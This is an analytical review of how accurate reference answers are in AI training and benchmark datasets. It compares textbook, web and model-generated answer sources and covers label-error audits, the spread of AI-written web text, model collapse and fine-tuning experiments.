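Many datasets reuse questions and answers from older ones, so a wrong answer can spread long after its original source is forgotten. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in seven test sets with 20,986 items. In some sets the task is to give the correct answer to a question, and in others it is to choose the best of several responses.

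Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing. It normally assumes that more able test-takers are more likely to give the correct answer. If the key is wrong, the relationship can reverse, because stronger models see through the mistake. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models and described the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ agrees with the key as

$$P = c+(d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),$$

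where $\sigma$ is a curve rising from 0 to 1, $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and $c$ is the chance that a very weak model agrees. The ceiling $d$ is the chance that an extremely strong model agrees. They fitted each item once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$, and flagged it if zero fitted better.

The method flagged 874 items, or about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, after reading other models' arguments for and against the key, judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer. It gave the same verdict on only 3% of the unflagged items, but 3% of about 18,300 would be some 550 problem items, compared with about 700 among the flagged ones. The method is good for choosing which items to review first, but it misses a large share of the problems. It can also flag a correct key when strong models all choose the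 same plausible wrong answer.

The share of flagged items ranged from under 1% in multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH to 32% in a part of RM-Bench, a test of how well models judge responses. That part often pairs a very short "better" response with a detailed "worse" one containing a planted flaw. Many of the short responses contained so little that the detailed one was more useful despite the flaw. The MATH items above Land and Bikel's threshold for manual review had duplicate options, which the conversion to multiple choice introduced.

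Some errors came directly from an older dataset. In a GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key has 150, as if Nancy ate only one a day. The multiple-choice version kept 150 as the correct option and didn't include 240.

In another case, the original answer was right but a later dataset has the wrong one. A calculus problem in SciBench, a collection of university textbook problems, asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path before it hits the ground. SciBench gives the correct distance, 209.1 metres. The test set MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a question with ten options and lists 198.7 metres as the correct answer, although 209.1 is among the options. JudgeBench, which tests models as judges, copied the wrong key, so it marks a judge correct for preferring a response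 that ends in 198.7 over one that ends in 202.7, even though both are wrong.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

Ranking the error rates doesn't establish which source is most reliable, and the table shows why. The table also includes Mahdavi and colleagues' check of forum answers.

| Audit | Who wrote the material checked | How items were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Experts | The whole exam, made to be difficult | 46% of items repaired, 28% unsettled |
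| *Beyond Accuracy* | Exam authors | Only questions that nearly all models missed | 2 wrong keys in 73 questions |
| Ansari and Liza | Human annotators | Problems whose formulas supported the label | 1.6% of tested steps had human reasoning errors |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Forum users; models rewrote the answers | A tenth of a test set, after filtering for agreement | 5% incorrect, 3% with no definite answer |
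| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 100 random problems, after selection by a reward model | About 15% wrong |
| *X-Coder* | Models | 150 random tasks | 12.7% wrong solutions |
| Liang and colleagues | Three models, one very small | Filtered to suit a test of error detection | 30.5% wrong |

The way auditors choose items can greatly change the error rate they find. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, generated 10,000 questions from NuminaMath and estimated that fewer than 30% were faulty. To avoid paying experts to read mostly sound questions, they first used a Qwen model to select a group with a higher share of suspicious ones. In the published set, 848 of 2,147 questions (39%) are faulty. Selecting items where models disagree with the answer key, as researchers have also done with physics answers, raises the share of errors in the same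 way. Choosing difficult questions for a test set may unintentionally raise it too, as can filtering training questions by difficulty.

Auditors also differ in how they treat ambiguous problems. In one GSM8K problem, James hires a carriage for four hours and gets the first hour free. The next hour costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If the last two hours cost $30 each, the total is $75, the stored answer. If the price keeps doubling, the total is $105, the answer most models chose. Land and Bikel call the item subjective, but a stricter auditor could mark the stored answer wrong, and a more lenient one could accept it.

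Such decisions can change the reported error rate substantially. Zhai and colleagues repaired 46% of HLE's items, but counting the unsettled items as defective too would raise the figure to 73%. Counting only the final answers that reviewers did not find valid, including the uncertain ones, would give roughly 37%.

### No audit of all three sources

A limited search of research preprints found no audit that checked samples of web-derived, model-generated and textbook-derived answers with one protocol, and no systematic check of textbook answer keys or solution manuals. Such studies may exist, but without them the central gap in the evidence is the lack of any direct measurement to support the claim that textbook answers are more reliable.

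The closest evidence on textbooks is indirect. HLE shows that expert authorship alone doesn't guarantee correct answers, which weakens one of Fan and colleagues' reasons for trusting textbooks. But HLE's questions were new and unusually difficult, whereas many textbook exercises are routine, and years of use give students and teachers a chance to report mistakes. So textbook answers may well be more reliable than HLE's, but these audits don't measure the difference.

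To compare the sources fairly, researchers would sample answers at random from each, match them by subject and difficulty, and hide their origin from the checkers. The checkers would record false answers, incomplete answers and faulty questions separately. They would then compare each wrong answer with the original page or book, or with the original response if a model generated it, to find out whether the error was already there or a model introduced it later.

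If one source had an error rate of 5% and another 10%, checking about 435 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three sources would need about 1,300 answers in total, roughly half the number of items that Zhai and colleagues examined. Smaller differences would require far more answers, such as about 3,800 from each source to tell 2% from 3%.

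## AI-written text in web sources

Without a direct audit of all three sources, the case for preferring textbooks to the web depends partly on Fan and colleagues' claim that AI-generated text has "saturated" web content. Researchers have since found that about a quarter of web pages contained some AI-generated text by August 2026, but much of the web text behind current reasoning datasets is older than that.

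### The web as a whole

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web and supplies much of the text for training language models. The pages come from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers count a page as AI-generated if a language model wrote its text or revised text written by a person.

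Programs that detect AI text make many mistakes, and the study had to correct for them. Its main detector, Open Pangram, is a small language model trained to recognise AI writing. Pages from before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so nearly all the flags on them are false alarms. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the older pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. In collections of known AI-generated text, it caught about 72% of the English examples and 36% of the others.

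If a detector catches a share $s$ of AI pages and wrongly flags a share $w$ of human ones, the share of pages it flags is $f = ps + (1-p)w$, where $p$ is the true share of AI pages. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{f-w}{s-w}.$$

If Open Pangram flagged 25% of English pages, with $s=0.72$ and $w=0.045$, the true share would be about 30%. Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction with separate false-alarm rates for different languages, page lengths and kinds of site.

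They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text. It measures how predictable a text is to language models. According to their fitted model, Binoculars flagged AI pages barely more often than human ones, so the estimates depend mostly on Open Pangram.

The corrected share for August 2026 is about 24%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working backwards from these rates gives a share of about 2% in early 2023, 11% in January 2025 and 15% in mid-2025. Fan and colleagues' word "saturated" was therefore an exaggeration in 2025, at least for the web as a whole.

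| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---:|
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

A site is central if many other well-connected sites link to it. The most central group includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, while the least central consists of personal sites and those of small businesses and local organisations. A dataset of English questions from commercial homework sites would therefore contain much more AI text than one from university pages, even if both came from the same crawl.

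### New sites

AI text is more common on new sites. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for sites whose informational text came mostly from language models. They scored 15 pages from each site with the AI-text detector Binoculars and trained a classifier on the spread of scores. Combining pages made a weak detector much more reliable, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.12% of sites archived in 2014.

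The share of sites that were mostly machine-written rose from 2.0% of those first archived in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% of those first archived in the first half of 2025. Across all 117,069 sites in the sample, which covers 2020 to 2026, it was 7.3%. These figures are lower bounds because the detector, Binoculars, misses text from many recent models. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with the website builder Wix, and their method detected none of them.

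In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) give a higher figure, about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. They used a different detector and included text people wrote with AI assistance, whereas He and Govindan counted only sites written mostly by models.

### Forums and question-and-answer sites

Many reference answers come from forums, where these methods work less well. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and scored each longer thread as a single document, so one AI-written reply among ten human ones could easily go unnoticed.

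Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, examined 3.8 million individual answers posted on 170 question-and-answer sites between January 2019 and March 2024. Liu tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure". From the second quarter of 2023, their use was about 14% above its earlier trend. Liu also tracked 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, and none rose by more than about 7%, so a general drift in vocabulary is unlikely to explain the increase.

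Compared with ordinary words, the listed words became about 29% more frequent on the third of sites where people edited the fewest answers, but no more frequent on the third where they edited the most. Editors deleting typical AI words can't fully explain this difference, because it also appears among answers that nobody edited. Users of heavily edited sites may have relied on models less.

None of this measures the share of answers that models wrote. Before ChatGPT, 5.6% of answers contained any of the 56 words, so a 14% increase would raise that share by less than one percentage point. But an AI-written answer might not contain any of these words, and people may have started using them more in their own writing. Liu also left out Stack Overflow, the source of some questions in NVIDIA's science data.

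Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers five days after the model's release. Its moderators said the answers read well but were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. According to *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved Stack Exchange questions, Mathematics Stack Exchange also forbids AI-generated content, while the cryptography and history sites allow it with proper referencing. These rules show that moderators worried about accuracy, but not how many AI answers they missed.

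He and Govindan cite other studies in which machine-written text grew sharply on Quora and Medium but slowly on Reddit. None of these measurements covers Art of Problem Solving, a forum that is a source for several of the mathematics datasets.

AI text can also end up on the same page as an old human discussion. In *Low-quality FAQ sections on closed threads*, AxelBoldt complained about question-and-answer sections at the bottom of closed threads on Physics Forums. One, beneath a reasonable discussion of cosmology, was "completely wrong" and looked AI-generated. Only visitors who weren't logged in, presumably including web crawlers, could see these sections. The forum decided to remove them. Hall of Dreams' blog post *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory* alleges widespread falsification of users' posts on the site. These are individual complaints, so they show how contamination might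 happen but not how common it is.

### Crawl dates and NaturalReasoning

A web-derived dataset contains pages as they were when a crawler copied them, so the figures for 2026 don't apply to older collections. NaturalReasoning, which Fan and colleagues give as an example of such a dataset, draws on DCLM-baseline and FineMath.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) builds DCLM-baseline from Common Crawl data collected before 2023. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so at most a month of that data was collected after its release. Earlier models had written very little web text, so the claim about saturation hardly applies to this source.

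FineMath is more recent. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (*SmolLM2*, 2025) built it by training a classifier to find web pages with clear mathematical reasoning. A user's copy of its strictest subset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, includes the date the crawler fetched each page. The dates run from May 2013 to September 2024, and 12 of the 26 pages in the preview were fetched in 2023 or 2024. The preview isn't a random sample, but one reason to expect many recent copies is that, according to Hugging Face's *FineMath* documentation, the builders collected the latest version of each page as well as the largest.

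A recent copy of an old page can include text newer than the page's original date. One of the 12 is a Physics Forums thread about inverse matrices, copied in August 2024, that has an unsigned summary above the first post. A different thread from the same forum, copied in 2019, has no such summary. A person or a model could have written the summary.

Visokay and colleagues report that the share of English-only pages with AI text rose from about 3% in early 2023 to 16% in January 2025. As a rough estimate, even if half of FineMath came from those two years and all of that half had the January 2025 rate, only about 8% of its pages would contain AI text. The true figure could be higher if FineMath's classifier favoured AI writing, which is often neatly organised into steps.

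Yuan and colleagues don't report how many of NaturalReasoning's questions came from each source. DCLM-baseline is more than 100 times as large as FineMath, but their filter for reasoning probably kept a much larger share of FineMath's pages. Whichever source supplied more questions, AI-written source pages are probably a minor problem for this dataset, because the Llama model that wrote its entries introduced far more AI text than the pages could have contained.

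The concern is greater for datasets built from later crawls. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), another collection of mathematical web pages, uses crawls from 2014 to 2024, so its newest pages were also crawled after ChatGPT's release. The concern applies to textbook datasets too, since Fan and colleagues' books also came from a web crawl and a model can write the text of a PDF as easily as that of a web page.

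### From AI text to wrong answers

Even where AI text is common, its effect on a dataset depends on how often it is wrong. If AI wrote a share $c$ of the answers, and the error rates are $e_h$ for human answers and $e_a$ for AI answers, the overall error rate is

$$e = (1-c)\,e_h + c\,e_a.$$

Suppose that 5% of human answers and 15% of AI answers are wrong (both rates are invented). With $c=0.24$, the overall error rate is $0.76\times5\%+0.24\times15\%=7.4\%$. The table also gives results for other invented AI error rates, with the human rate kept at 5%.

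| Share of AI answers | If 3% of AI answers are wrong | If 15% are wrong | If 30% are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| 24% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 11.0% |

AI answers would lower the error rate of web sources if they were more accurate than the human ones. The combined error rate always lies between the human and AI rates, so AI text can make web answers worse, but it can't by itself make them worse than answers taken directly from equally accurate models. Web answers might still be less reliable than model-generated ones if a dataset builder uses a better model than those used to write the AI text on websites.

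The relevant $c$ is the AI-written share of answers that enter the dataset, which can differ from the share on the web. If a quality filter were twice as likely to keep an AI-written page as a human-written one, a share of 24% would become 39%, and the error rate in the first example would rise from 7.4% to 8.9%. A filter that favoured university sites would have the opposite effect.

There is little evidence about the error rates of AI-written web text. Dolezal and colleagues compared monthly samples of new websites from August 2022 to May 2025 to see whether false statements became more common as AI text increased. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and not statistically significant, although three quarters of the US adults they surveyed believed that AI content was exposing them to more false information.

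This is weak evidence that AI text is harmless. With so few months to compare, only a correlation of about a third or more would be significant. A comparison of months can also miss a difference between human and AI pages if something else about the web changed over the same period. The evidence also comes from general web pages, and models may make more mistakes when solving hard problems. Liu cites an earlier study by Kabir and colleagues that found ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were often wrong, though users still preferred them to accepted human answers about a third of the time. That study tested an early version of ChatGPT, and current models are much better at programming.

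### Training on earlier models' output

A longer-term worry is that models will learn from web text written by earlier models, generation after generation. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) made this problem widely known as model collapse. In the paper's experiments, where each generation learned from the previous one's output, rare content disappeared first, and later generations reproduced the original data less and less accurately.

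Rare content can be lost when models train on other models' output. Suppose 1% of human solutions use an unusual method, and a model learns from 100 random solutions. The chance that none of them uses the method is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the model then never uses it, a successor trained only on that model's solutions has no examples of it.

This assumes that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when new data is added to the old instead. They proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the error then stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow, whereas it keeps growing when data is replaced. In the example, the unusual method would remain available because the original human solutions would stay in the data.

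Researchers have since disagreed about how reassuring this is. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) argues that researchers use the term "model collapse" for several different things and that the most alarming predictions rely on unrealistic assumptions.

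Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so human text from before ChatGPT remains available, and DCLM-baseline consists almost entirely of such text. But a pipeline that keeps only the newest copy of a page may replace human text with AI text. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites that had pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of these sites, the later pages looked distinctly more machine-written, compared with about 1% when they shuffled the dates.

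Dolezal and colleagues expect model collapse to matter mainly for pretraining, because later stages of training mostly use newly generated data. Datasets such as NaturalReasoning are an exception, since they turn web pages into material for those later stages. A model's wrong answer can do harm in these datasets even without many generations of retraining, because the model that checks the answer may make the same mistake.

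## Comparisons of models trained on the three kinds of answer

Researchers can also judge a dataset indirectly, by training a model on it and testing the model. If textbook answers are more accurate than web or model-generated ones, a model trained on them should score higher, other things being equal. Models trained on textbook-based data have usually scored slightly higher in such tests. But other factors are rarely held constant, and changing the model that writes the solutions can affect scores more than changing the source.

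### Four datasets and one base model

Fan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, each on a different science dataset, and compared them on 14 test sets. The datasets were TextbookReasoning, NaturalReasoning, Nemotron-Science and SCP-116K, which pairs questions from the web with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

Fan and colleagues first removed leaked test questions from the training data. The usual method looks for identical strings of words, so it misses paraphrases. They instead found the five most similar test questions for each training question and used Llama 3.3 to check whether any of them was a paraphrase. This flagged 164,000 questions in Nemotron-Science, 66,000 in NaturalReasoning and 19,000 in SCP-116K. Removing them lowered the average score for SCP-116K by 1.6 points and changed the other averages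 by less than half a point. The datasets' ranking did not change.

| Test | TextbookReasoning | NaturalReasoning | Nemotron-Science | SCP-116K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of all 14 | 58.33 | 57.44 | 56.15 | 53.68 |
| SciBench (calculation) | 44.06 | 40.78 | 23.44 | 28.60 |
| OlympicArena (calculation) | 34.37 | 33.61 | 29.14 | 23.33 |
| MATH (calculation) | 71.44 | 68.90 | 66.96 | 74.10 |
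| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 34.34 | 31.31 | 29.29 | 29.80 |
| MedQA (multiple choice) | 55.85 | 56.56 | 65.28 | 50.27 |
| MedMCQA (multiple choice) | 56.25 | 54.86 | 58.47 | 52.47 |
| PubMedQA (multiple choice) | 74.00 | 74.20 | 76.80 | 63.40 |

The averages fit the usual ranking of textbook answers first, then web, then model-generated, but the individual tests fit it less well. The models trained on TextbookReasoning and Nemotron-Science each score higher than the other on seven of the 14 tests. Without SciBench, where the TextbookReasoning model leads by 20.62 points, the difference between their averages falls from 2.2 points to 0.8. The Nemotron-Science model leads on all three medical tests, by as much as 9.4 points.

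Fan and colleagues attribute Nemotron-Science's advantage in medicine to format. They describe its questions as entirely multiple choice, a format that prepares a model for multiple-choice tests but not for calculation. That is plausible, but format would also explain the textbook model's lead on SciBench, where the answers are numbers. SciBench's problems also come from university textbooks, and the leakage check would remove a paraphrase of a SciBench problem but keep a similar exercise from the same chapter.

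The model trained on TextbookReasoning leads the one trained on NaturalReasoning by only 0.89 points. It scored higher on eight tests, lower on five and the same on one. Tossing a fair coin 13 times would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the textbook model leads by six questions.

The lead also depends on how much of each dataset the model is trained on. With a random 298,000 questions from TextbookReasoning, the average fell to 56.18. A random 436,000 from NaturalReasoning gave 57.41, almost the same as the full set. A selection of 173,000 from Nemotron-Science, which left out the easiest and most suspicious questions, gave 57.40. The textbook subset therefore scored lowest of the three, although the Nemotron-Science subset was much smaller.

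### Who writes the solutions

One ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method) used the textbook pairs before refinement, and the average score fell from 58.33 to 13.15. Most of the tests are multiple choice, so even random guessing should score higher than 13.15, and the drop can't be used to estimate how many textbook answers are wrong. More likely, the raw answers taught the model to reply too briefly, without reasoning or a final answer that the scoring program could find. The result shows that refinement makes textbook pairs usable for training, but it doesn't separate the effect of corrected answers from that of added steps and better formatting.

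Fan and colleagues also compared two models for the rewriting. They report an average of 55.50 with Llama 3.3 and 58.33 with DeepSeek-V3, but the second figure doesn't fit the category averages beside it. Those are 37.63 for five general science tests, 64.54 for six specialised ones and 75.73 for three in mathematics, which gives

$$\frac{5(37.63)+6(64.54)+3(75.73)}{14}\approx 57.33.$$

The paper also reports the same category averages, with an overall score of 57.33, for a version of TextbookReasoning without the explanations that DeepSeek-V3 added to bare answers. The overall average in the comparison of rewriting models is probably wrong. If so, DeepSeek-V3's advantage over Llama was 1.8 points, not 2.8.

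Even 1.8 points is twice TextbookReasoning's lead over NaturalReasoning. When Llama rewrote the textbook answers, the score was 55.50, below the 57.44 for NaturalReasoning, a web dataset whose training responses Llama also wrote. This isn't a clean test, because NaturalReasoning has more questions and Llama wrote its responses from scratch, but it suggests that TextbookReasoning's lead comes at least partly from DeepSeek-V3.

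A further ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of the answers. Fan and colleagues selected 55,000 hard questions from TextbookReasoning and had DeepSeek-V3 solve them without the book. Training on these solutions gave an average score of 58.28, compared with 58.33 for the refined textbook answers. DeepSeek-V3's solutions led to slightly better results in mathematics and the specialised subjects, and slightly worse results in general science. The 0.05-point difference doesn't support Fan and colleagues' view that having the source passage reduces hallucination.

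It also doesn't show that the two kinds of answer are equally accurate. The 55,000 questions are about 8% of the dataset, and the rest presumably stayed the same. If 20% of DeepSeek-V3's solutions to them were wrong and only 5% of the refined answers were (both rates are invented), the error rate for the whole dataset would differ by about 1.3 percentage points. The effect of that difference could easily be too small to detect with a single pair of training runs.

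### The same teacher for different datasets

Yuan and colleagues compared NaturalReasoning with WebInstruct and OpenMathInstruct-2 by training Llama 3.1 8B on up to 2.8 million questions from each. WebInstruct contains question-answer pairs extracted from web pages and refined with language models. OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mathematics problems that a model generated from GSM8K and MATH, with answers chosen by majority vote.

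| Score with 2.8 million questions | NaturalReasoning | WebInstruct | OpenMathInstruct-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 55.55 | 14.46 | 59.25 |
| GPQA | 30.13 | 26.12 | 26.45 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.71 | 37.54 | 31.99 |

The model-generated dataset scored highest on MATH, which is unsurprising because it was built partly from MATH problems, but it did much worse than NaturalReasoning on the broader MMLU-Pro. NaturalReasoning also beat WebInstruct on all three tests, although both come from the web. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to NaturalReasoning's harder and more varied questions. More data did not always help, as WebInstruct's GPQA score fell from 29.02 with 500,000 questions to 26.12 with 2.8 million.

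However, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the responses in NaturalReasoning, while older Mixtral and Qwen models wrote those in WebInstruct. In *DESIGNER*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by having one large Qwen3 model write new responses for both datasets. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 304,181 questions from each. On MMLU-Pro, WebInstruct scored 72.83 and NaturalReasoning 72.39, so the earlier nine-point gap disappeared. WebInstruct was also ahead on two of the other three tests. The stronger base model may also have narrowed the gap, but much of NaturalReasoning's earlier advantage probably came from its responses.

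Using the same teacher model to write the answers for every source removes one confound (a difference other than provenance that could explain the result). It also removes the original web answers from the training data, so the comparison provides some evidence about the questions but almost none about the reference answers.

### Books and web pages in one pipeline

Liu, Zhao and colleagues used the same method to build two datasets: DLR-Book, with 3.04 million questions from books, and DLR-Web, with 1.66 million from web pages. DeepSeek-R1 read a passage and five outlines of how examiners had constructed other exam questions, then used the most suitable outline to write a new question with a short reference answer. A large Qwen3 model then wrote a long response for training.

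To compare the sources, Liu and colleagues took 282,857 questions from each dataset, with the same number in every subject, and trained Qwen3-8B on them. The book data did better on most tests, especially the hardest ones, but they describe the difference as small. They also compared random samples of 304,181 questions without matching the subjects:

| Test | DLR-Book | DLR-Web |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 86.43 | 86.32 |
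| MMLU-Pro | 74.98 | 73.81 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 60.35 | 58.89 |
| SuperGPQA | 47.04 | 47.23 |

The GPQA-Diamond scores are averages over ten attempts at the test. For each model, the standard deviation between attempts was about two points, larger than the 1.5-point difference between the models. With the full datasets, the difference grew to about six points, but DLR-Book is nearly twice as large as DLR-Web, and enlarging the book data had considerably raised the score of the model trained on it.

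This is the best-controlled comparison between books and the web, and it gives books a small advantage, but only as a source of questions. The Qwen3 model wrote the training responses from the questions, so a wrong answer printed in a book could not have entered them directly. DeepSeek-R1's reference answers weren't used as training text either. In a sample of 10,000 items, they agreed with the Qwen3 responses 71% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to open-ended questions that have no single correct answer.

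Even the books' advantage as a source of questions may come from their questions being harder. A model rated 55% of DLR-Book questions as very hard, compared with 47% of DLR-Web questions. Liu and colleagues also filtered the two sources differently, selecting web pages for reasoning and book passages for readability and educational value.

### Reference answers as a filter

If reference answers are reliable, using them to discard bad training responses should help. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 12,349 science questions chosen for their similarity to ones in GPQA. A model judge compared Llama 3.3's responses with the reference answers and accepted 7,646 of the responses. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct once on all the responses and once on only the accepted ones.

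| Training data | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 31.82 | 49.79 |
| All 12,349 responses | 31.82 | 49.92 |
| The 7,646 accepted responses | 32.15 | 50.06 |

Dropping 38% of the data therefore raised the scores by 0.33 and 0.14 points. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference answers are useful. But each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond is worth 0.51 points, so the gain there is less than one question. They averaged the scores of the last three saved versions of the model, and over all three, training on the filtered data led to two more correct answers out of 594.

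Training on the full set had barely changed the model, so removing the set's worst responses could hardly make much difference. The test is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the reference answers, which could be very good or quite poor and still give this result.

Yuan and colleagues got a larger gain on GPQA-Diamond without any reference answers. The 8B model wrote 32 responses to each question and scored them itself. They then trained it on the highest-scoring response to each question, leaving out questions where even that response scored poorly. This raised GPQA-Diamond to 35.02, about six questions above the starting point, and the MMLU-Pro score was the same as after training on the filtered data.

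Filtering may even lower performance. In *Logics-STEM*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) pooled DLR-Book and DLR-Web with many public datasets and had one teacher model answer all the questions. If a response didn't match the reference answer, the teacher tried once more. They kept responses that still didn't match, and report that discarding them had lowered performance in their experiments. One possible reason is that a filter removes many of the hardest questions along with the wrong answers. It also removes correct responses when the reference answer is wrong.

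### Web answers as rewards

All these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, where the model may never see the original reference answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on that answer more directly. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this method with answers from the web.

The researchers started from WebInstruct, went back to the original pages and dropped questions without a clearly identifiable human-written answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro then selected about a million questions with short answers that a verifier could check. A second Gemini model wrote eight solutions to each question, and the researchers removed questions where all eight failed or all eight succeeded, which left about 230,000.

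People can post answers on websites without anyone checking them, although Ma and colleagues say that keeping only human-written answers helps to ensure that humans have verified them. The eight solutions are a better check because they remove false answers that Gemini never reaches, but false answers that match a common mistake can remain.

This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro from 47.7 to 58.9. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from the same base model but mainly on mathematics problems, scored 59.4. Human-written web answers can therefore support effective reinforcement learning. But Ma and colleagues varied the mix of subjects and the verifier, not the source of the answers, so their experiments don't show whether textbook or model-generated answers to the same questions would have worked better.

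Their figures also show how unstable small tests can be. For what appears to be the same 7B model, they report a GPQA-Diamond score of 38.8 in the main results and 34.3 in a later comparison, though its other scores are the same in both. The difference is about nine questions, more than TextbookReasoning's six-question lead over NaturalReasoning on the same test.

*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares models from both projects on the same five tests. General-Reasoner was trained on web answers with reinforcement learning. The MegaScience models were trained with supervised fine-tuning on the combined collection, slightly over half of which comes from textbooks.

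| Base model | General-Reasoner | MegaScience |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 31.6 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 38.9 | 39.0 |

The web-trained model is ahead at the smaller size, and the two are level at the larger one. Because the training methods differ, the scores can't show which project had the better answers. Chen and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a pool that included both projects' data, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It averaged 40.2 in its comparable, shorter-response mode, higher than either 14-billion-parameter model. In these comparisons, changing the training method and the pool of questions thus had a much larger effect than any difference between sources.

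### Differences besides provenance

The datasets differ in several ways that could raise or lower a model's score even if every reference answer were correct.

| Confound | How the data differs | Evidence that it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | A model rated 31% of NaturalReasoning's questions as very hard, but under 4% of WebInstruct's | Selecting Nemotron-Science questions by difficulty raised the average by 1.25 points, with less than half the data |
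| Answer format | Nemotron-Science is mostly or entirely multiple choice; TextbookReasoning has worked solutions | Nemotron-Science does well on multiple-choice tests and badly on SciBench |
| Teacher | Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions | Changing the model that rewrote the textbook answers moved the average by about 1.8 points |
| Response length | TextbookReasoning averages 410 tokens; DeepSeek-R1's solutions are much longer | Longer training responses went with lower scores for Qwen2.5-7B |
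| Leakage | The paraphrase check removed 27% of Nemotron-Science and 6% of NaturalReasoning | Removing leaked questions lowered SCP-116K's average by 1.6 points |
| Subject mix | About 65% of TextbookReasoning is mathematics | Training General-Reasoner 7B only on mathematics lowered its SuperGPQA score by 4.4 points |
| Size | After the leakage check, NaturalReasoning had 1.08 million questions and Nemotron-Science 447,000 | Using less than half of TextbookReasoning lowered the average by about two points |

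Some of these effects also depend on the model being trained. For Qwen2.5-7B, Fan and colleagues found that datasets with longer responses tended to give worse results. But when Liu and colleagues trained the stronger Qwen3-8B on 304,181 book questions with long responses from a newer teacher, it scored about 60% on GPQA-Diamond. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the same base model scored 46.5% after training on MegaScience, which is four times as large but has short solutions. The teacher differed as well as the length, so this doesn't prove that longer responses are better. Still, a ranking of datasets on one base model may not hold for another, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own choice of Qwen2.5-7B.

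Adjusting the scores for all these differences wouldn't work well, because there are only a handful of datasets and the differences tend to occur together. Nemotron-Science, for example, combines multiple-choice questions, long responses, a particular teacher and heavy leakage, so nobody could tell from its average score how much each contributed.

### The same questions with three answer keys

A cleaner experiment would keep the questions fixed and change only the answers. Researchers could collect textbook exercises that come with answers, find web pages that answer the same exercises, and have a model solve the exercises without seeing either source.

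In reinforcement learning, researchers would use each key to reward attempts by the same base model, with the same verifier and settings. For supervised fine-tuning, one teacher would write several solutions to each question, and the researchers would build a training set for each key from the solutions whose answers match it. They would keep the same number of examples in each set. Style, length and teacher would then be nearly the same in all three.

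Most questions would probably have the same answer in all three keys, so only the disagreements could produce a difference. They would also allow a direct comparison of accuracy. For two keys $A$ and $B$, the difference between their error rates is

$$e_A-e_B = P(A\text{ wrong},\,B\text{ right})-P(A\text{ right},\,B\text{ wrong}).$$

Questions on which both answer keys are right or both are wrong don't affect which key is more accurate. If two keys disagreed on 5,000 of 100,000 questions, experts would only need to check those 5,000, or a random sample of them, to compare the keys' accuracy. Chen and colleagues' pipeline already checks for identical questions with conflicting reference answers when it merges datasets, so similar pools could supply some of the questions for this comparison.

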